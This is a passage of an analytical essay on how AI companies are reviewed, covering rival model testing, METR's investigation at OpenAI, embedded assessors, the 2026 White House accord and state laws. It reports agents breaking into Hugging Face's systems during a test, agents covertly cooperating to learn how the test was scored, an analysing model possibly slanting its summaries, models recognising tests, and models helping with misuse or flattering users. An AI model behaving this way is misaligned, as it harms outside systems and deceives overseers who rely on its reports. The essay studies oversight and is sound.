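OpenAI tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI (2025), its testers used the public API through which outside developers access Anthropic's models. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model itself, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

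OpenAI also ran the tests on its own models for comparison:

| What OpenAI tested | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer when a user pushes the other way | Best, slightly ahead of o3 | o3 close, the others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around a model's safety training | Weaker | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Answering hard factual questions without looking anything up | Refused up to 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
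| Scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weaker | o3 among the best, o4-mini weaker |

Anthropic tested for sabotage, self-preservation, sycophancy (flattering users even when they are wrong) and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 did best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Claude was more cautious, but it regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

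The results for o4-mini are a good argument for companies testing each other's models. It resisted jailbreaks well in OpenAI's tests but was too willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's. The tests looked for different weaknesses, so the results don't conflict, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's jailbreak results would have thought the model safer than it was. OpenAI also found that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, covered situations it did not usually prioritise. Many of Anthropic's other tests closely matched OpenAI's own research agenda, so the two companies may still share some blind spots, as nuclear operators did before Davis-Besse.

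OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the exercise. It did not aim for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. One test replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's models, which probably made Claude look better. Anthropic's stated aim was also modest. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, it wanted to help the field of alignment evaluations mature.

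This was only a partial peer review, because each company used its own tests rather than an agreed standard and had no procedure for checking later whether the other had fixed anything. OpenAI replied to several of Anthropic's findings by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released three weeks earlier. Those improvements may well be real, but OpenAI assessed them itself.

Access also depended on goodwill. Techzine reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew the special access it had given OpenAI because of a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Still, a reviewer that can lose access over an unrelated dispute cannot guarantee follow-up checks.

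### What a model's answers cannot show

Tests of this kind provide evidence about how a model behaves, but they cannot show whether its developer ran the tests its safety framework required, who saw the results, or how well the developer protects the model's weights. A company could skip every promised test and still release a well-behaved model by luck. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested models that were already on sale, but the most important promises in a safety framework concern decisions made before release.

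Even the evidence about behaviour is incomplete, because a model may act differently if it recognises a test. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for signs that three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found none. But it cautioned that the models could still recognise some of its safety scenarios as artificial.

METR, an outside nonprofit that had earlier compared companies' safety frameworks, ran a wider exercise in February and March 2026. It assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies, not single models, which is closer to what a review of safety frameworks needs. A rival that tests a public model learns almost nothing about how the model's developer uses agents internally. According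 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR argued that companies should keep records of such incidents and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the worst ones. OpenAI then asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

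Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They describe the work in unusual detail in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The visit was meant to last two days. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out in their draft reports that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

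They checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check can't be done with a questionnaire like the OECD's or by a rival using a public API.

With this evidence, METR could establish that agents meant to work separately had cooperated on a large scale, and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. But OpenAI had set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions excluded a good deal:

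- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how far the agents had compromised security
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

METR could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments. It also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model to analyse it. That model had also taken part in the attack. Its summaries sometimes favoured the agents, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

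OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

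Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote to concerns that most reviewers have but few write down. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

On LessWrong, one commenter objected that METR's report could not be called independent "in any sense", because METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another regretted the report's limits but thought it much better than having only OpenAI's own account. The second commenter is more convincing about what happened in July, because METR checked the records and disclosed the gaps. The objection about independence is fair when such a report is used as proof that OpenAI is well run, but METR did not offer it as that.

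### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not make the details public.

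Korbak gave a different account, saying OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he added. Wang said the stated reason for hers was her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believed that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

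In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to the press and argue that they followed the rules in place at the time. They write that the investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still developing its policies while it was under way.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The letter is one side's account, and its authors have reputations to defend. OpenAI's account leaves out the facts needed to check it, though employers often have legitimate reasons to keep such details private. Companies will soon stop letting reviewers in if they can't enforce rules about what their staff tell them.

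The dispute still matters for reviews. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had compiled the records, and would have understood much less without those conversations. If employees believe that a colleague lost his job for talking to METR, they will probably be more guarded with the next reviewer, even if they are wrong about the reason. The letter says that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but there is no independent evidence of how many feel this way. It asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever account is true, because they would protect honest employees and make real violations easier to prove.

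Peer review would put staff in an even more delicate position. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. A visiting reviewer from Anthropic or Google would need many conversations like these, and in each one staff would be sharing information with a competitor.

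Visiting reviewers need to talk with people on site because those people usually know more than the reviewers do. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO's inspectors had not discovered how bad things were, but engineers who worked alongside the operators revealed it.

### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It described the programme as part of how it would keep its promises under the White House accord, which also requires companies to hire auditors.

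The four organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control. Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more a contractor than a reviewer.

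Apollo's terms with OpenAI address some of the objections to the July investigation. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how any removals affect its conclusions. These terms are a little like consensus minus one, which lets a reviewed country object to a report but not suppress it.

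The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes a problem hard to report if an employee reveals it and there is no written trace. After the October dismissals, such an employee may also wonder how easily OpenAI could identify them.

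Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but he welcomed the choice of partners and the fact that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI appears to have narrowed its voluntary commitment within about two months, although it may yet expand the programme.

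### Peers or independent reviewers?

Peers have more expertise than outside evaluators. An engineer who has trained a frontier model knows where the awkward compromises are, whereas METR's investigators spent part of their six days learning how OpenAI had assembled its data. But the gap is smaller than it was between power companies and most outsiders, because people often move between AI companies and evaluators. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo.

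That movement creates its own conflicts of interest. Apollo is now assessing a company that recently dismissed one of its founding members, and other evaluators may hope to work at the companies they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. Independent reviewers also need the company to invite them back, as METR admitted. A rival has more direct conflicts. It could exaggerate a fault to gain customers, or understate one in the hope of similar treatment. The 2025 results show no obvious sign of exaggeration or leniency, but each company chose its own tests, and neither had much to lose from the other's findings.

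Companies' desire for secrecy is the strongest argument for using independent reviewers rather than competitors. OpenAI showed METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts but let it publish only 30 direct quotations, because it regarded the rest as valuable intellectual property. It would almost certainly not have shown those transcripts to Anthropic. Reviewers from competing companies would therefore probably see less of the most important evidence, however expert they were.

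Neither kind of reviewer has yet shown that it will publish damaging findings against a company's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering results about each other, but they had agreed to do so and most of the faults were already known. METR published a detailed account of a serious failure, but OpenAI had disclosed the incident first and could edit the report. A harder test would be an undisclosed breach of a safety framework, discovered a week before a major release. A competitor might be glad to publish that but would be unlikely to have seen the evidence. An independent assessor might have the evidence, but would need terms that stopped the company from delaying the report until after the release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, ask for time to fix problems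 before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less so when a company has broken a safety commitment.

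## The White House accord of September 2026 and its hired auditors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Each company agreed to have an outsider check its safety controls, a step the 2023 promises to the White House had not required. OpenAI presented its four outside assessors partly as a way of keeping this commitment.

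### Four layers of control

The accord has fewer than 400 words. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its content, which consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
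2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking followed a series of incidents in which the signatories' models had broken into outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but committed to them either way.

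Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support and that administration officials helped shape the text. The companies therefore largely wrote their own rules, much as the American Petroleum Institute did for oil companies.

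More than 30 people attended the White House meeting, but only six companies signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 promises, attended but did not sign. Microsoft builds its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out. No Chinese or European developer signed.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but in practice it is soft law. It creates no new legal duties, and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

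Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Under the accord, however, each company hires its own checker, and nothing requires the companies to examine one another as they would in peer review. The regular meetings are the only part the companies carry out together. If they agreed on common standards there, peer reviewers could later use those standards.

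### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on five deadlines. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns. The commitments below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
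|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only whether the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the roadmap exists and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
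| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Little, and the company has promised only to try |

These promises are much more specific than most from 2023, and a company that announces no roadmap by December 31 will clearly have broken one. But the order is awkward, because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. The board committee may meet on the day those standards take effect, before any auditor has finished, so its first review of compliance will probably rest on the company's own account. Still, an auditor needs time to learn how a company works, and directors could use the first meeting to ask for a proper plan.

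The outside auditor's job also changed. In September, it was to assess whether the company's controls worked. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing models without examining the company's conduct.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already brought in outside evaluators, so the December deadline for hiring one probably changes little for them. It matters more for SpaceX and Meta, which got much lower grades from the Future of Life Institute.

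### What the companies have not settled

A company may choose its auditor, but there are few candidates. Specialist evaluators know frontier models best, but some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. Accounting and consulting firms have more experience auditing companies but know less about the technology.

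Anthropic uses both kinds. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Income from the partnership is probably small for a firm of Accenture's size, but a strict rule on independence would have to specify whether it counts, and the accord has no such rule.

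The audit standard is a bigger weakness. The auditor must judge whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak control can pass if it works as designed. The minimum standards due in January might help, but the White House calls them "internal", and it is unclear whether all six companies will adopt the same ones. Even a good standard may quickly become outdated. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

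The accord also leaves auditors' access to negotiation. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, but another signatory could give its auditor only selected documents and still claim to have met its commitment.

The accord does not require the audit results to be published. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. Anthropic has gone further and said that METR will publish its results. Private reports can still do some good if they reach people with power, as INPO's reports to nuclear executives did. Directors normally have that power because they can dismiss a chief executive, but at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

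The accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor in December, release two models in the spring and receive the first findings in the summer.

### Two proposals for filling the gaps

Researchers had worked on most of these questions before the accord. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent outsider assess whether a company is following its own framework. They address six questions: who reviews, what information the reviewer sees, how to judge compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect decisions about models, and when to hold the review. For each question, they suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches, so a company could start small.

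A reviewer who reads only the documents the company supplies can find contradictions in them but will probably miss a test that nobody wrote down. Interviews and access to internal systems would make such an omission easier to find. The company could disclose the review by announcing that it had taken place, from which customers would learn little, by publishing a summary of the findings, or by releasing the whole report with sensitive passages removed.

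Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews can leak secrets, cost money and damage a company's reputation, but think practices from other industries can reduce these problems. The risk to reputation is partly intended, because it discourages companies from breaking their promises. A greater weakness is that a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes broader audits. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and would also compare its systems and practices with outside standards. They would need deep but secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit justifies. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to today's better outside evaluations.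 The fourth involves continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company, and governments might want this level of assurance before relying on an international agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Such a scale would be a useful addition to the accord. All six companies can announce that they have hired an auditor, but customers cannot tell whether that auditor spent a week reading documents or had months of unrestricted access. Brundage has an interest in the idea because he leads a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. But the levels would also make weak audits easier to recognise, which some audit firms may not welcome.

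Neither proposal removes the conflict of interest over payment. If each company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The signatories could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors to companies, which would at least stop a company from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one. INPO's pooled funding is a partial precedent, though critics still doubted INPO's impartiality. A public agency could choose the auditors instead, but it would need a law or the companies' consent.

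### A promise without a penalty

Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, raised the main objection to the accord when he asked the news agency AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Barbry considered the audit the most powerful part of the document but thought it would not prevent further incidents. Other critics disliked the vague wording and wanted legal liability. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord.

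The administration is an unlikely enforcer. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Outsiders will reasonably want someone else to check for breaches, though this doesn't show that officials will overlook one.

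There is still a decent case for the accord. Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation, and the companies agreed on the text within about a week of Zuckerberg's conversation at the state dinner. A binding law would have taken far longer and might not have passed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. The accord also puts responsibility on boards of directors, who can delay a release, whereas many of the officials in the OECD's bribery group could only write a memo when they returned home.

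Barbry, despite his doubts, said that companies cannot simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A signatory that visibly ignored the accord would give legislators a good argument for a law. The threat of legislation is probably the accord's main source of pressure, and it will weaken if the public loses interest or the companies decide that Congress will never act.

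Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord a start. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for stricter measures, including mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, France and Russia did not join them.

### The state laws

Several American states have already made some of these commitments compulsory. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

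| | In effect from | Main duties of large developers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 2026, with dates from December | Four layers of controls and audits | Yes, with no date for finishing |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
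| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |

California and New York require a company to explain its safety practices but not to hire anyone to check the explanation. The accord does require companies to hire auditors, who should start at least a year before those in Illinois. If the companies use that year to settle questions of access and method, the first compulsory audits will be better. But they could also use it to establish very light audits and then persuade Illinois to accept these as normal practice.

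Another advantage of the state laws is that a company cannot avoid them by declining to sign. Microsoft and Amazon are outside the accord, but a state law applies to any developer that meets its definition. Congress could still override the states, and some members have already tried.

### When a false statement becomes an offence

California's law can give a developer's voluntary promise legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so. Suppose a large developer chooses to write into its framework that an outside auditor will examine every major model before release. If it then releases a model without the audit, it has broken the law by violating its framework. If it also tells the public that it followed the framework, it has probably broken the law a second time. The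 state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's attorney general will also be able to sue over false statements.

Federal law offers a similar route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order, with fines if the company later violates it. The FTC's chairman helps lead the AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so the agency knows what the signatories promised. It is less clear whether the FTC would sue one of them, since Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

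Investors can sue too. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have public shareholders, who may have a claim if a company misled them about its safety practices and the share price fell when the truth came out. Such claims could cost far more than a state fine, and a $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that gains $100 million by skipping a test.

This kind of law punishes companies for false statements but leaves much of their conduct unregulated. A company can still weaken its framework openly, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. California also excuses false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies are fairly safe using vague wording, because it is very hard to prove that a company lied when it called its controls "robust".

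Prosecutors also need evidence, and a hired auditor could help most by providing it. If the auditor publishes a report that a company skipped a test, and the company claims on its website that it ran every test, the attorney general has most of what a case requires. If the report goes only to a board committee, the attorney general may not learn of it unless an employee comes forward.

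## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the White House accord and the other checks on AI companies with the older peer reviews.

| Case | Who reviews | Can the reviewed party block the report? | Access to inside records | Publication | Follow-up | Cost of failure | Legal backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD bribery group | Two other countries, with OECD staff | No | Short visit, interviews with officials | Full report | Verdict on each recommendation | Repeat reviews, letters, rarely a public warning | Binding treaty | Better laws, patchy prosecution |
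| FATF | Mostly other members | The full membership adopts it | Visit, enforcement records | Grades and lists | Progress reports, dated action plans | Public listing | Soft law, though some national laws use the lists | Much better laws, modest results |
| OECD economic and environmental reviews | OECD staff and other members | Probably for economic reviews, less so for environmental ones | Visits and interviews | Full report | Mostly the next review | None | None | Half of economic advice at least partly adopted, cause unclear |
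| INPO (nuclear plants) | Inspectors and staff from other companies | INPO sets the grade | Two weeks on site, plant data | Private grades | A plan for each problem, extra checks | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums | A regulator can close plants | Plants ran better, INPO's share unclear |
| Scorecards on AI companies | Academics and campaigners | No | Almost none | Full scores | New editions of some | Bad publicity | None | Few clear changes |
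| OECD reporting framework for AI | Nobody | The company writes it | None | The company's answers | A new self-report each year | Removal from a list | None | Several leading developers never filed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | A rival | Both agreed to publish | None, only models on sale | Test results | None | Embarrassment | None | Found faults, mostly known ones |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | An outside nonprofit | No, but OpenAI could remove details | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Edited report | None agreed | Embarrassment | None | Explained the incident, but not whether OpenAI kept its commitments |
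| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | The company need not publish | Negotiable | Not required | A board committee | None | None, though some state laws punish false statements | Too early to tell |

No case is strong in every column. The bribery group comes closest, but most of its penalties are mild.

### When a promise holds

The chance that others find out about a broken promise has two parts, because reviewers must first detect the breach and then publish it honestly. A party that weighs only gains and losses will therefore keep its promise when

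*g* < *d* × *h* × *c*

Here *g* is the gain from breaking the promise, *d* is the chance that reviewers detect the breach, *h* is the chance that they then publish it honestly, and *c* is the loss from exposure.

In a hypothetical example, a company would gain 100 by skipping a safety test. Reviewers have a 0.5 chance of noticing and, if they notice, a 0.8 chance of honestly publishing what they found. The company would lose 200 if exposed. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 80, less than the gain of 100, so it skips the test.

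The next table gives the change in each number that would reverse this, if the other three stayed the same.

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Better detection | *d* above 0.625 |
| More honest publication | Not possible, because even *h* = 1 gives an expected cost of only 100 |
| A larger loss from exposure | *c* above 250 |
| A smaller gain from the breach | *g* below 80 |

Smaller improvements can also be enough in combination. If detection rose to 0.6 and honest publication to 0.9, the expected cost would be 108 and the company would run the test. But because the three terms are multiplied, one very low term can keep the expected cost low even when the others are high. If honest publication were certain but the chance of detecting the skipped test were only 0.1, the expected cost would be 20.

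### What the condition explains

The condition helps explain why reviews improve laws more than enforcement. A missing law is almost impossible to hide, so *d* is close to 1. Reviewers find it much harder to tell whether prosecutors dropped a case for a bad reason. Passing a law also usually demands less of a government than enforcing it, so the government gains less by refusing. The cases can't separate these two explanations, and both probably matter. Both explanations apply equally to an AI company that publishes a safety framework but neglects the tests in it.

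Outsiders can improve detection if they know when to submit information. The OECD invites anyone with relevant information to send it in when the bribery group starts an evaluation. The UNCAC Coalition (2026), a network of civil society groups, notes that the bribery group and the FATF also publish calendars of upcoming reviews. INPO and METR relied more on direct access.

The bribery group's rule of consensus minus one protects honest publication, but not completely, because the OECD publishes outsiders' submissions only if the country under review agrees. There is also a case for letting that country approve the report. The OECD argues that consensus adds weight to the conclusions of its Economic Surveys, and a government would find it awkward to disown criticism it had accepted. Consensus may therefore raise *c* while lowering *h*. When a party wants to hide a breach, the lower *h* is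 likely to matter more, because that party can refuse to approve the damaging sentence.

For a private review like INPO's, *h* is the chance that an honest finding reaches someone who can impose a loss, such as a director, the insurer or the regulator.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Most of the stronger reviews came with a treaty, a list or a regulator, so it is hard to tell what the review itself contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested review without penalties in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They based their experiment on the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets and then review each other's progress.

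The players were 195 students in Germany, in groups of five. Each had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which they could keep or contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100.

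This gave the players a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group had passed 50 chips, another red chip was worth an average of €0.45 to each player, with €0.05 from the payment and €0.40 from the lower risk. The group gained €2.25, but the player who gave up the chip paid €1 to get €0.45 back.

Each group chose a target, and then each player pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see what the others had done. In three versions, the players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) and saw everyone's average grade. Depending on the version, they gave the grades after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect payments.

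Groups that graded after the pledges or at the end set significantly higher targets than groups without grading, and pledges were somewhat higher in all three versions with grading. But contributions fell short of pledges in every version, and were not significantly higher when grading took place after the pledges or between the rounds. Groups that graded at the end contributed 19% more on average than groups without grading, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their average risk of losing the €20 was 62%, compared with 84% without grading.

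Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review is more likely to affect targets and pledges than contributions. That is a fair reading, but each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on contributions. A fall from 84% to 62% would be valuable if it were real.

Right after the pledges, players who promised more got better grades. At the end, they got worse grades than players who had promised less but contributed the same amount, because they had fallen further short of their pledges. Scorecards that grade the text of AI companies' safety frameworks are more like the early grades, which rewarded promises before anyone could see whether players would keep them.

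The condition for keeping a promise predicts much of this. The players saw every contribution, so detection was certain, but the only penalty for exposure was a bad grade from strangers. Officials who meet their peers four times a year may care more about embarrassment than these students did. They also have far more at stake than a few chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg found that when a player gave five chips or fewer in the first round, the others responded by giving less in the second. Only one of the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had such a player, while the six worst groups had between one and two on average. In any group of competitors, a review that reveals one member's breach may therefore encourage the others to follow, unless the breach also leaves that member worse off.

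### Friends and rivals as critics

The loss from exposure also depends on who does the exposing. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) studies this in the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. Any UN member can make recommendations, and the reviewed country must say publicly which ones it accepts.

Terman and Voeten sorted 41,066 recommendations into three levels of severity. Countries accepted 96% of the mildest, which were mostly praise or requests for very small changes, but only 56% of those that demanded a change in behaviour. Terman and Voeten then looked at four kinds of ties between countries: similar voting at the UN, military alliances, arms sales and aid.

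Governments made milder recommendations to countries that voted like them. A one-standard-deviation increase in voting similarity lowered the average severity of recommendations by 0.13 on the three-point scale. But the same increase also made a country six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation of the same severity on the same kind of issue, and eight points more likely when the recommendation was among the most demanding. Countries were also about five points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them arms. The evidence on alliances and aid was mixed.

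Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility. A friend has little reason to criticise unless the criticism is sincere, so the government takes it as a sign that the relationship is at risk. In terms of the condition, a friend is less likely to publish a harsh finding but can do more damage with one.

Another possible explanation is that friends know which demands a government is already willing to meet and choose those. Terman and Voeten controlled for the subject and severity of each recommendation, but three levels of severity are too crude to rule this out. Countries also don't always act on the recommendations they accept. Terman and Voeten cite an estimate that, after two and a half years, countries had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19% of the others. Some of that gap must come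 from countries accepting what they had already planned to do.

AI companies could easily dismiss a competitor's criticism as marketing. A large customer or important investor would be harder to dismiss, but might prefer to keep quiet.

### Why a powerful member can ignore its peers

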